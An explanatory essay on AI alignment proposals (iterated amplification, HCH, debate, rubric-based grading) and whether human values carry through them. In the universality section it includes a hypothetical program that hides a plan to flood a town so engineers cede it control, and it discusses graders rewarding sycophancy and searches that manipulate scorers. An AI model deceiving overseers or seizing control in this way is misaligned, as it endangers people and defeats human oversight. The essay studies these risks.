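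This result does not rule out showing that a particular program is safe, and designers may restrict themselves to programs they understand. The same work notes that a record of amplification is a finite tree of subquestions, so a checker who replays it always finishes. But a replay only shows that everyone followed their card, so the record will pass even if the card was for poisoning the reservoir.

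### An optimum that training may never reach

The discussion so far has assumed, as the proof does, that the model is optimal. The commenter who read Hubinger's post literally argued that no one could build such a model, because it would have to solve problems outside P. The commenter concluded that safety arguments about the optimal model do not apply to real machines.

Shah replied, under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, that trained models will of course not be literally optimal, but that it is still useful to know what would happen if they were. The commenter answered that this was compatible with the argument, and it is, because Shah was defending the theorems as a check on an idealised scheme, while the commenter was denying that they show a real one is safe.

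Lechner and colleagues made a similar objection in November 2026, that a winning strategy for an honest debater may exist even though no training process can find it. They also cite the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine (or a quantum version of one) can efficiently simulate any physical computer. If it is true, even a vastly superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system seems to solve such cases, as AlphaFold does when it predicts the shapes of proteins, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces.

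Newer theorems do not require debaters to have impossible computing power, so that part of the commenter's argument fails for them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Brown-Cohen and colleagues with showing that debate can be "doubly efficient", meaning that both the debaters and the judge run in polynomial time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a protocol of this kind, in which the number of questions that need the oracle grows more slowly than the computation under dispute.

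The debaters still have to learn the winning strategy, however, and an efficient strategy is not much more use than an inefficient one if training cannot find it. In some of the cases that Lechner and colleagues construct, two competing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while two cooperating debaters make only a constant number of mistakes.

The gap between optimal and real models seems more serious for safety than for capability. A system that gets 1% of questions wrong may still be extremely useful. But we can't use a theorem about the optimal model to predict which questions a real model will get wrong, and they could be the ones where a mistake does the most damage.

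### What the proofs do support

If a model imitates one human who can solve only problems in P, the model can solve only those problems too. Capability proofs show that amplification and debate can, at least in principle, solve problems outside P by combining small contributions from people who could not solve them alone.

Proponents of a safe scheme have to show this too. In his survey of proposals, Hubinger finds doing nothing as unacceptable as a dangerous plan. It has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe, but it leaves the world as exposed to other people's AI systems as before. He therefore assesses every proposal on four points, and a capability proof is relevant to only one of them. The last column of the table below applies this section's arguments to his list.

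| Hubinger's criterion | The question it asks | What a capability proof contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would we like a model that really pursued the training objective? | Nothing, since Ruth and Carl give the same objective |
| Inner alignment | Will training produce a model that pursues that objective? | Nothing, since the proof assumes an optimal model |
| Training competitiveness | Could a team that is ahead afford this training without losing its lead? | Nothing, since the proof puts no limit on training |
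| Performance competitiveness | Can the finished system do the work that people want from advanced AI? | Some support, since the scheme can exceed one human |

Even the support in the last row is limited. Hubinger writes that amplification's performance depends on whether HCH can solve the hard problems that people actually have. If some of these require flashes of insight that a tree of humans cannot reproduce, the scheme will fall short. A proof that the tree can simulate any halting program doesn't help much here, because someone would first have to find the right program. But a system may not need to solve problems outside P to be very useful. One commenter on his complexity post imagined an AI that invents a fast method for estimating a wind turbine's efficiency, a problem that was already in P but for which nobody had written the program.

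Hubinger's hope for outer alignment is that HCH consists entirely of humans and that designers can control what those humans do. All the optimisation would then come from the humans, and not from, say, ideas that spread through the tree because they are good at spreading. But the two parts of this hope are in tension, because the most reliable way to control the humans is to give them exact rules, and the more exact the rules are, the less it matters that the people following them are human. Hubinger does not say how much control he has in mind. Looser control, such as training people to think carefully and to flag strange messages, might leave some room for their values.

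### The experiments of 2018

In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program. In the shuffling task, for example, the program might be asked where element 5 ends up after 13 identical shuffles. It queries the learning model X for where 5 ends up after six shuffles and gets 40, then queries X for where 40 ends up after six more and gets 12. Finally, it looks up where a single shuffle sends 12 and returns that as its answer, without ever having access to the whole shuffle.

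Besides shuffling and finding shortest paths, the tasks were finding a variable's value from a list of 64 definitions, summing a function over all strings that match a pattern, and finding the label of the tree that contains a given point. X began with problems of size 8 and moved on to larger ones, up to 64, whenever it correctly predicted at least 85% of its training answers. Training called the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times for each task, while ordinary supervised learning required tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require many more examples of splitting, but they think learning to split a problem will generally remain easier than learning to solve it.

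The program returned a question mark instead of an answer when the replies it received were inconsistent or inconclusive. In the shortest-path task, it did so if X proposed a next point that was not connected to the starting point. A rule determined these refusals, so Carl would have returned the question mark in exactly the same cases as Ruth.

These results show that a model can learn a task without a reward function and without anyone who cares about the outcome. X learned what counted as a good answer from the way the program combined the replies. Supporters of amplification can reasonably find this somewhat encouraging, because they hope X would learn human value judgements the same way if the replies contained any. But a program that adds numbers and follows arrows contains no value judgements for X to learn, so success in such an experiment is evidence about learning but not about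 values.

Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the methods that researchers had proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) have since tested a related method with people. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, they collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. In one condition, a model split the task, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the human, which partly reversed the roles in amplification.

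On a set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. The raters could change its answers, but they mostly reviewed what was already there. Across all the tasks, groups of three raters were right on 64.5% of questions with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions the model got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without it. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish that the help caused the difference. Although these raters had no rule card, a rater who accepts whatever the model fills in is as easy to replace as Ruth.

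## Listing the places where human judgement can enter

A capability proof specifies what the human does at each step, but a working scheme also depends on other decisions. Somebody picks the question, writes the instructions, deals with refusals and chooses which answers the model will learn from. Replacing Ruth with Carl made no difference inside Hubinger's proof. To find where the human's values can still affect the answers, we can make the same swap at each of these decisions and ask how many answers it could change.

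### Six decisions to check

| Decision | Whose values enter | How much they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Which question to ask | The user, and anyone who rewords the request | Everything, since the tree answers only the question it receives |
| What procedure to write | The designers | Every answer that the procedure fully determines |
| What to reply at the bottom of the tree | The workers there, unless a rule fixes the reply | Usually a small share of the result, but more if many branches ask the same thing |
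| How to combine the replies | Whoever sets the weights, either a worker or a designer | Every case in which the replies point in different directions |
| When to stop or raise a flag | The worker who raises it and the person who deals with it | Only the cases that somebody flags |
| Which answers to train on | The team that collects and filters the data | Potentially any answer of the finished model |

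Someone like Carl could even influence the choice of question. If he had taken the rescue service's call and passed on the question "Which villages can we reach most cheaply?", the same honest workers would have planned a different rescue.

At the bottom of the tree, a worker's influence depends on how often the same question comes up. If the result is the average of 27 replies, a worker who shifts one reply by 10 points moves the result by less than half a point. But a trained model that always gives the same reply to "Does a patient's age matter?" could affect every branch that includes the question.

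The person who asks the subquestions need not be the one who weighs the replies. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up tasks, considers how to limit each person's thinking time while others work on the subquestions. One option is to have the person write a simple program in advance to combine the replies, which means deciding how much each consideration counts before knowing any of the facts. Ought prefers to hand the half-finished task, with notes, to a new worker whenever replies come in, so a different human reads the replies.

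The rule for combining replies can matter even when the replies stay the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions while two other models graded its answers. Training on the average of the two grades produced a score of 0.307 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Also ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the graders disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but if the graders disagree because a case involves a contested value, the same rule removes that case from training without anyone having to decide it.

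A flag, by contrast, lets the worker say that a case needs a decision, but whoever responds to the flag makes that decision. The designers still have to choose what the system does while it waits for a response, and in an emergency that choice may determine the outcome.

Gaps in training data can undo careful human work. If one training question in a thousand concerns patients over eighty, a model could get all of those wrong and still be right 99.9% of the time. Even good coverage may not be enough. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines how people who compare AI answers rank conflicting principles. It reports that reward models, which learn to predict people's choices, can copy those rankings closely, but the language models that developers then train with such rewards may not learn them.

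### Three pictures of the human in HCH

How much each decision matters depends on what sort of human makes it. The researcher William Saunders distinguished three ways of picturing the human in HCH, and argued that people who think only of the simplest one misunderstand why HCH might be safe.

In the simplest picture, the human is Bob, whom the designers hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Bob reads a question of reasonable length, thinks briefly, and either answers or sends subquestions to other workers. The case for safety is that Bob means well, has human concepts, and reasons as humans do. He also has to write to the other workers in ordinary language, so somebody can monitor the messages.

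The next picture replaces Bob, the human in HCH, with a lookup table. A team of AI safety researchers under Alice writes down 100 million questions that they believe cover all human reasoning. For each question, they write the subquestions to ask and some simple code that combines the replies. Bob's good intentions can no longer be a reason to trust the system, so Saunders points to what Alice's team knows about AI safety, what they have proved about the system, and how it has performed in demonstrations. The rule card in a capability proof is an extreme case of such a table, with only two entries in Hubinger's simplest proof.

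In the last picture, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions safely, and Bob studies it and applies its rules while the team checks his work. Bob acts as a compressed version of the full table, which would be too large to write down. Saunders compares him to a translator, who can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could list every such sentence with its translation. The case for safety again rests on Alice's team, who must now also be able to predict what Bob will do after reading the manual.

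Saunders thinks the hired-worker picture leaves out the part that could make HCH safe. He thinks a tree of well-meaning workers might be safer than a computation with no humans in it, but he would find it hard to trust as it grew. The tree could hand control to an unsafe computation, either by accident or because a worker thought it was a good idea. A team that designs the process in advance can at least look for such problems. He leaves open how much of this design work is necessary.

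### Ten beds and fourteen patients

Suppose a hospital has ten free beds and fourteen patients its doctors want to admit. Nine are so ill that any sensible rule would give them a bed, and three can safely wait until tomorrow. That leaves one bed for either Nadia, who is 34, or Oskar, who is 81. The doctors estimate that Nadia has a 60% chance of surviving without the bed and 90% with it. For Oskar, the figures are 20% and 60%.

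The bed adds 30 percentage points to Nadia's chance of survival and 40 to Oskar's, so a hospital that wants to save as many lives as possible should give it to Oskar. But suppose Nadia can expect another 50 years if she survives, and Oskar another 8. Then the bed adds an expected 0.3 × 50 = 15 years to her life and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 years to his, so a hospital that wants to save as many years of life as possible should give it to Nadia. The doctors' estimates are the same in both calculations.

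If Bob is a hired worker who receives the question "Who should have the last bed?", he might ask others how much the bed would help each patient and how long each could expect to live afterwards. By asking the second question, he already lets age count, which someone who thought age irrelevant would not do. Bob might also ask a colleague whether lives or years matter more, and the colleague would answer from personal conviction. If Carl replaced either of them, the bed could go to a different patient. The hospital sees only the final answer and may never learn that it depended on the judgement of two strangers.

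With the lookup table, Alice's team made the decision long before Nadia fell ill. Under one entry, the system asks for each of the two patients' survival chance and remaining years, and the entry's code multiplies each patient's numbers and returns the patient with the larger result.

The size of the table also forces the team to make a choice. If each patient belongs to one of four grades of illness and one of five age groups, there are 20 types of patient. Even if we ignore arrival order, fourteen patients can make up 818,809,200 different waiting rooms, about eight times the number of entries in the whole table. Comparing two different types at a time takes only 190 entries, so Alice's team would almost certainly use pairs. But a rule that compares patients in pairs cannot take account of the whole group. It could turn away everyone over seventy without any entry specifying this, and a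 doctor who saw the full list might well object.

In the manual, Alice's team might write "Give the bed to the patient who would gain the most from it." Bob then has to decide whether a gain means a better chance of survival or more years of life. If he practised on similar cases during training, the team has in effect decided for him. Otherwise, he must use his own judgement, and another worker with the same manual might choose the other patient. Unlike the table, Bob can also recognise a typing error, such as Nadia's age entered as 340, and carry on.

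| Picture | Value judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hired worker | Whether to ask about remaining years, and whether years or lives count | Bob and his colleague, on the day |
| Lookup table | To multiply chances by years, and to compare patients in pairs | Alice's team, in advance |
| Overseer's manual | What "gain the most" means | Alice's team if the training covered it, otherwise Bob |

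The hospital does not appear in the last column. It can make the choice only by building it into the question, for example by asking which patient would gain the most years of life. If the hospital just asks who should have the bed, it leaves the choice to Alice or Bob.

### Does this mean solving reasoning in advance?

A commenter saw a drawback in moving the responsibility from Bob to Alice. The researcher Daniel Dewey had liked amplification because it learns to reason in ways that people endorse, so researchers do not have to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system. He contrasted it with highly reliable agent design, a research programme that starts from formal theory. The commenter asked whether requiring Alice's team to write the table would mean relying on researchers to solve everything first again.

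Saunders agreed to some extent. A team with a lookup table needs a way to fix every mistake, which could take a great deal of work. With a manual, Bob can catch some mistakes himself, though not many if he sees only a little of the problem at a time. But Saunders thought the task still differed from designing a reasoner from formal theory, because the table would be much longer than the design. The team can use the extra length for redundancy, such as a copy of every question with each typing error that leaves the meaning intact, or a thousand extra questions that check whether something has gone wrong.

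Redundancy helps with mistakes that Alice's team can anticipate, but a thousand checks on the arithmetic of survival chances would all pass even if the team had never considered whether age should count. Saunders accepted that the designers need processes that can correct any way the reasoning could fail. He concluded that the problem might be easier than the formal programme, but was still tricky.

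### The "human transistors" objection

If the humans only carry out what Alice's team has written, it is unclear why anyone should pay for them. Wei Dai (2018) argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that an overseer who sees only small pieces of a task cannot use much of what a person knows about language and other people. In the discussion, Saunders suggested that the right comparison was with a community of AI researchers rather than one person who has fifteen minutes to think. The community could take a long time to work out how to train an overseer and a group of assistants to notice when a request is ambiguous. He granted that this looked hard and might fail, and he wanted to see experiments.

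Dai replied that this seemed as hard as writing an algorithm that models people and reliably detects errors in its own model. The overseer and assistants cannot use their natural ability to understand others, so the scheme would use them as "human transistors" that carry out mechanical computations. Dai asked why researchers who could write such instructions wouldn't just program a computer with them.

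Christiano gave two answers. The one he thought more important is that researchers may be able to write an algorithm that works but is too slow to use, perhaps exponentially so, and amplification could turn it into something competitive. A program for the hospital could score every way of choosing ten patients out of fourteen, since there are only 1,001. With 100 beds and 140 patients, there are more than 10³⁵ ways, too many for any computer to check. But a model trained by amplification might learn to give nearly the same answers directly, as X learned to find shortest paths from a program that only split up the problem.

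His other answer was that humans can express much more than hand-written code, even if the designers show them only small inputs to be sure that no input can mislead them. Suppose a worker reads a single sentence from Oskar, "Don't go to any trouble on my account," and has to say whether Oskar is refusing treatment. Most people could make a fair guess, but it would be hard to write a rule that did as well for everything a patient might say.

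If amplification only speeds up an algorithm, the system's values come from the people who wrote the algorithm. In the hospital program, those values are all in the scoring rule. If the system also relies on small human judgements, the workers' values can enter too, though only a sentence at a time.

Dai pointed out that the slow-algorithm answer leaves no need for a human overseer, because a program could take the human's place from the start, and perhaps some other way of approximating that program would then do better. Christiano, who invented the method, agreed that any alternative would be a fine replacement if it could compete with deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network learns from rewards, but he knew of none. He also estimated that if amplification works at all, there is about a 50% chance that it will work without a human overseer.

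Dai still found it hard to imagine any training for the overseer that would not amount to "execute this hand-coded algorithm". Christiano didn't share that intuition and thought researchers would learn more by looking for a safe set of basic reasoning steps than by comparing intuitions.

In a later discussion, Christiano played down the human's contribution further. He said that most value judgements come from the process H takes part in, rather than from H directly. H need not be especially creative or wise, and only has to help construct a process that responds appropriately to evidence. He compared H to the outside contractors AI companies already work with, who discuss difficult cases with each other and with the people who design the task. If a model's outputs included bribes or threats to the contractors, the team would flag that model and coach the contractors.

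His critic in that discussion answered that every decision is implicitly a value judgement if the worker can reply in free text. The hospital case supports both of them. Bob might never be asked whether old people matter less, and most of his work might be arithmetic, but he can make age a factor by choosing which subquestion to write. A form with a few fixed options would give him less room to do this and give the form's designer more influence over the decision.

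### Models that grade by a written document

Something like Bob and his manual already exists in AI training. Developers write a constitution (a long document on how a model should behave) or a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer). They then have one language model use it to grade another model's answers, and the grades shape what the second model learns. Researchers can keep the document fixed and change the grader, which is the same as Ruth and Carl's swap but with models instead of people.

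Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, show what such a document settles and what the grader adds. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude into 329 criteria, which they revised over several rounds. One criterion, for example, concerns overstating certainty, and another concerns excessively harsh feedback. Most of the criteria rarely came up in their experiments, so they worked with 89 of them.

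A list of criteria does not determine how much each one counts. To find out, Gaebler and colleagues had three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, score a set of answers on every criterion and also rank the answers overall with guidance from the constitution. They then fitted weights that best predicted each model's rankings from its scores. The reward for an answer is the weighted sum

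R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉,

where sᵢ is the answer's score on criterion i and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The document supplies the list of criteria, and the grader's rankings supply the weights.

Claude's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, such as praising a poem because its author likes it. But the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, so the reward favoured sycophantic answers. The weight was close to zero for Qwen, and it was negative, as the constitution would suggest, only for GPT-OSS.

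Changing the sign of one weight can change which review wins. Suppose only accuracy, with a weight of 2, and sycophancy matter. A frank review scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.1 for sycophancy, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The flattering review wins by 1.85 to 1.65 if the weight on sycophancy is +0.5, but the frank one wins by 1.55 to 0.95 if the weight is −0.5.

Because the weights were visible, the researchers could correct them. When they penalised sycophancy, all three models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for types of text left out of training. This is like Alice, in the hospital example, reading Bob's decisions, noticing that he had departed from the manual, and overruling him.

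The form of the document can also keep a grader's bias out. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered the rankings so that they increasingly favoured job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. An ordinary reward model learned the bias and passed it on to the model it trained. The rubric-based reward passed on very little, because its criteria measure whether a model treats men and women differently but not whom the difference favours. The same limit also works against good values, because the reward has little way to learn anything graders care about that no criterion describes.

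Other experiments have produced different results on how much the grader matters to the finished model. Liu and colleagues used one rubric to train the same small model with each of five graders. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, so its score rose about twice as much with the best grader as with the worst. A language model also marked HealthBench, but the choice of grader made a similar difference on science questions with known answers, where scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. The grader affected style as well. On a sample of the medical questions, 97% of answers reached a 4,000-character limit after training with one grader, compared with 16% after training with another.

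*QUBRIC* (2026) reports the opposite result. Three graders, including one much smaller than the others, produced models of comparable quality from the same questions and rubrics. According to the paper, a grader needs to apply the rubric reliably and tell good answers from bad ones, but need not be highly capable in general. Part of the difference may come from how the graders used the rubric. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, each grader read the whole rubric and returned a single score, so it had to decide how much each criterion counted. In any case, two models with the same average score can still disagree about Nadia and Oskar.

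Graders disagree most visibly when they judge single cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models checked 5,000 answers against OpenAI's published specification for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of the answers, o3 with 35.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One disputed answer was a detailed science curriculum for a religious home school that left out evolution and climate change. The graders had to decide whether the omissions broke a rule about being factual, and o3 found no falsehood in the curriculum.

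Some of the differences look like habits of the grader. In *SpecEval* (2025), which compared graders on three companies' specifications, Gemini 2.0 Flash was consistently lenient and GPT-4.1 tended to be strict. Both gave their own answers slightly higher marks when grading against their own company's specification.

But graders can also disagree without bias, because principles conflict. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. A grader who puts accuracy first may prefer an answer that mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour, while one who puts calming the user first may prefer an answer that recommends rest. Both graders want the model to be accurate, to avoid frightening the user and to refer them to experts. They differ only in how they rank these aims, and the document doesn't specify a ranking.

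*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a way to measure how much a document leaves open. The method gives the same case to many reasonable interpreters and records the share P(y) who reach each verdict y. The spread is the entropy,

−Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if two verdicts get equal support. Suppose ten graders read "Give the bed to the patient who would gain the most from it," and seven choose Nadia while three choose Oskar. The entropy is then about 0.88, so the sentence has decided very little and the choice of grader decides most of the rest. If Alice's team adds "measured in years of life", all ten should choose Nadia and the entropy should fall to 0. Agreement alone does not prove that the document made the decision, however. Ten models that learned from similar text might all have chosen Nadia before anyone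 added those words, because they share an assumption about age that nobody wrote down.

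## Checking whether the values of the parts pass to the whole

Suppose the hospital fills its tree only with people it would trust with any patient. Alice's team has watched each of them work through practice cases, and they all choose well. This doesn't guarantee that the tree will choose well, because a system can be misaligned even when every part is aligned. A valid inference from the parts to the whole would be very useful, since nobody can inspect a tree of millions.

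### The Chinese Room in reverse

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a counterexample in a critique of amplification that includes replies by Christiano. It builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English sits in a room and receives slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. The person uses a rule book to work out which characters to send back, and readers outside believe a Chinese speaker wrote them. Searle argued that because the person doesn't understand Chinese, the room as a whole doesn't either.

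Yudkowsky thinks the room could understand Chinese even though the person in it doesn't. If so, the person's lack of understanding isn't evidence about whether the room understands, and he sees no better reason to expect the person's good values to carry over to the room. The person's preferences don't affect the room's answers, even about food. If a slip asks what the room would like to eat, the rules may produce the characters for roast duck, and a vegetarian would copy them out without knowing what they mean.

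Yudkowsky had earlier asked Christiano what a large amplified system would look like before distillation. By his account, Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, without any of them having any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate. The people are limited to one day because designers could not collect enough training examples if each one took a month of somebody's work.

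Yudkowsky then set the bureaucracy the task of inventing Hessian-free optimisation, though each worker starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. This method trains a neural network by using both the slope of the error and how that slope changes to choose each adjustment to the weights. For a network with a million weights, the full table of these changes (the Hessian) would have a trillion entries, so the method calculates only the table's effect on one direction at a time.

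Yudkowsky wanted an example that no everyday comparison could explain well enough for an engineer to use. The workers can leave notes, but whoever reads them also starts out knowing only arithmetic and has one day to work. If the bureaucracy does invent the method, he expects that it will have run a program that none of its members understands, just as a dog trained to operate a Turing machine would not understand the program it was running.

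Letting the workers break the rules when they see fit doesn't solve this because, like Ruth, they can't tell which slips lead to harm. Suppose one job in a hundred is harmful, and slips with two rows of numbers to multiply are equally common in harmful and harmless jobs. A worker who refuses all such slips will stop 99 harmless jobs for every harmful one. Yudkowsky argues that an agent's alignment applies to what the agent understands, and good people who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether someone is using it for good or evil.

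The counterexample shows that a group of good people doesn't always act well, though some groups may. Yudkowsky asked Christiano which narrower assumption would guarantee that Christiano's group acts well.

### Exact and inexact copies

Yudkowsky conceded that if designers could build an exact imitation of a good person, it would have exactly that person's alignment. He was willing to call Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman reasonably aligned, and would have been more or less content to give either of them control of the universe, expecting them to give it back. He also thought that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things.

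Exact imitation appealed to him because it avoids a problem with training on results. Suppose we reward an AI for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. We can easily check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out mobile phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer wouldn't add anything like that, because the programmer wouldn't.

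If the copy is inexact, how much of this protection remains depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky would still trust a copy that behaved just like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, if we knew this was the only difference. But if we know only that people can't tell the copy from the original, the copy could do anything that people can't detect. Numerical similarity, such as a small average difference between outputs, would give little protection against a clever opponent who chose where the outputs differed.

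He also doubted that anyone could get an exact copy without already having a dangerously powerful AI. It is harder to play Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku that a scholar couldn't tell the difference than it is to beat him. People are far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Amplification also needs more than copies of single people, because each round of distillation imitates a group made up of imitations.

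The bureaucracy problem would remain even if the copies were perfect. In a tree of exact copies of Christiano, each of whom sees only one slip of paper, everyone has Christiano's values, but the tree can still run a program that none of them understands.

### Christiano's induction

Christiano agreed that aligned agents can form an unaligned whole and that perfect imitation is not a plausible plan. He said he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". In his view, misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures, not simply from combining parts. Such pressure exists when something in the system searches for whatever best achieves an end that people would not endorse. On this view, nothing pushes the system towards harm if no such search starts.

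His argument is an induction over the rounds of amplification. With distillation written out as a step of its own, it has three premises.

1. The first, weak agents do no harmful optimisation.
2. If a set of agents does none, designers can combine them into a more capable group that also does none.
3. If the group does none, designers can distil it into a faster agent that does none.

If all three hold, the agents stay free of harmful optimisation however many rounds follow. They pass on the absence of a certain kind of search, which is much less than a full set of human values. The agents may also do their tasks badly. Christiano expected imperfect imitations to "mess up all over the place", and wanted a design in which a less intelligent copy makes more mistakes but doesn't start to work against people.

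The third premise depends on two techniques he regarded as hard, unsolved problems. One is informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer with access to the new model's internal workings detects whether it has chosen an action for a hidden side effect. The other is reliability, finding the situations in which the model would behave worst or proving that there are none. He said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

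The second premise can fail even if every worker means well. Yudkowsky imagined a bureaucracy that runs an evolutionary search for proposals its workers will approve of. The workers score the proposals, and the system keeps and varies the highest-scoring ones. After enough rounds, the winners may be the proposals that best manipulate the scorers. Christiano accepted that this would put everyone "back to square one". Amplification works only if it can increase capability without such a search.

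An induction over many rounds also needs premises that almost never fail. If each round preserves the property with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then all ten of ten rounds preserve it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

The second premise is the one to check against the strategy when a reader already has a capability proof. Hubinger's strategies could also run the evolutionary search, so someone would have to show separately that the programs the designers intend to run do no harmful optimisation.

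### Can people divide up hard thinking?

Christiano thought the disagreement depended on whether people can split hard thinking into pieces small enough for the workers without having them run a program that nobody understands. If they can, somebody in the tree understands the purpose of each step, and that person's judgement can affect the step. Otherwise the tree is either too weak to be useful or a Chinese Room.

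Yudkowsky doubted that a group of one-day workers of below-average intelligence would ever invent fire or the wheel. He also compared amplification to a network that plays Go a little better the longer it runs. We could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, run that one for longer, and repeat. But if the original stops improving at some point, so will its successors, because the procedure never checks who wins. Christiano agreed that amplification can't outdo a human who thinks for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he believed that people working for only a short time each would eventually converge on good enough answers.

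In a later discussion, a critic added an argument from the theory of computation. Some calculations have to happen in order, so a hundred people can't finish them a hundred times faster. If the people work one after another, each can hand on only a limited amount of text, and some calculations probably can't be done within that limit. Designers could avoid both limits by having each person imitate a single logic gate, but the system would then be another version of Searle's room. The critic also said that Ought had tried to split tasks among people years earlier and that it hadn't worked.

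Christiano had hoped to settle the matter with experiments, although machine learning in 2018 was far from being able to invent new algorithms. Teams of AI agents can now do much harder work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led, and the other 999 expected it to assign them parts of the problem. They tracked their work in a shared database. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done.

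This is good evidence that a large team can divide up very difficult reasoning, but the case differs from Yudkowsky's in important ways. Each agent was already strong at mathematics, and the team began with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas from the earlier project. Most importantly, a program checked every step of the proof, so the theorem would be just as certain if no agent had understood the whole argument, or if some had tried to make it fail. No comparable check exists for a decision about who gets the last hospital bed.

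### Universality: knowing what the computation knows

The workers' good values didn't help in the bureaucracy because the system knew things that they didn't. This suggests adding the premise that the overseer is *universal*, meaning that it knows, in the relevant sense, everything that the computation it oversees knows. Christiano proposed a definition of universality for systems that answer questions, such as a team of humans or HCH. He has written that the alignment of amplification largely depends on whether HCH meets this definition.

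We can find out what the overseer A believes by asking it. A computation C may not answer questions, or may answer them dishonestly, so we have to ascribe beliefs to it by interpreting what it does. If C plays chess, we might suppose that it is trying to win and infer its beliefs about the rules, or suppose that it is trying to play like a human and infer its beliefs about people. Christiano wants A to match the beliefs that *any* reasonable interpretation would find. No fixed overseer could do this for every C, since someone could always build a larger C, so A gets somewhat more resources than the computation it oversees.

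A can't have a better estimate than C of every single quantity, because C will sometimes guess luckily. Christiano therefore compares them from the viewpoint of a third party, for instance us. Let E stand for our expectations, E<sub>A</sub> for the overseer's, and E<sub>C</sub> for those we ascribe to C. The overseer *dominates* C if

E[ X | Φ(E<sub>A</sub>, E<sub>C</sub>) ] = E[ E<sub>A</sub>[X] | Φ(E<sub>A</sub>, E<sub>C</sub>) ]

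for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever we learn about what A and C believe, we still expect the overseer's estimate to be right on average. A universal overseer dominates every C, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it.

#### A program that plans to deceive

Suppose a program advises a town on when to open a dam's gates. Engineers have checked 1,000 of its recommendations, and all were sound. Tonight it recommends opening the gates. Its internal simulation gives a 90% chance that this will flood the lower town, and it has calculated that in the confusion the engineers will hand it control of the pumps.

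Let X be 1 if the town floods and 0 if it doesn't. An overseer who sees only the good record might put the chance of a flood at 1%, so E<sub>A</sub>[X] = 0.01. A reasonable reading of the simulation gives E<sub>C</sub>[X] = 0.9. If we knew both numbers, and knew that the simulation had predicted the river well in the past, we would expect a flood. We would be trusting the program's hidden estimate over the overseer's, so the overseer does not dominate the program. An overseer who had found and understood the simulation would also say 0.9, and could keep the gates shut.

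More checking of the same kind wouldn't help. "The program always gives sound advice" and "the program gives sound advice whenever engineers can check it" predict the same 1,000 successes. If the first seemed 20 times as likely as the second before the checks, it still does, and the second still has a 1 in 21 chance of being true. One commenter on Christiano's proposal worried about such odds because an iterated scheme relies on them repeatedly. With 100 independent programs like this one, the chance that all of them always give sound advice is (20/21)¹⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Christiano replied that bad advice in the unchecked cases is probably not catastrophic by itself. It becomes catastrophic when the program uses those cases to push the system off course, as this one does.

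#### What universality would add

A universal overseer would supply the informed oversight that Christiano's induction needs. It would have all the information a new model has, including any plan against the overseer, so we wouldn't expect such a plan to succeed. The overseer could also use that information to benefit people, so a safe system need not be less capable than an unsafe one.

The overseer has to know what facts the model has learned, but doesn't have to be able to rebuild the model. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data much faster than a person could by hand, but probably contains no knowledge that the person lacks.

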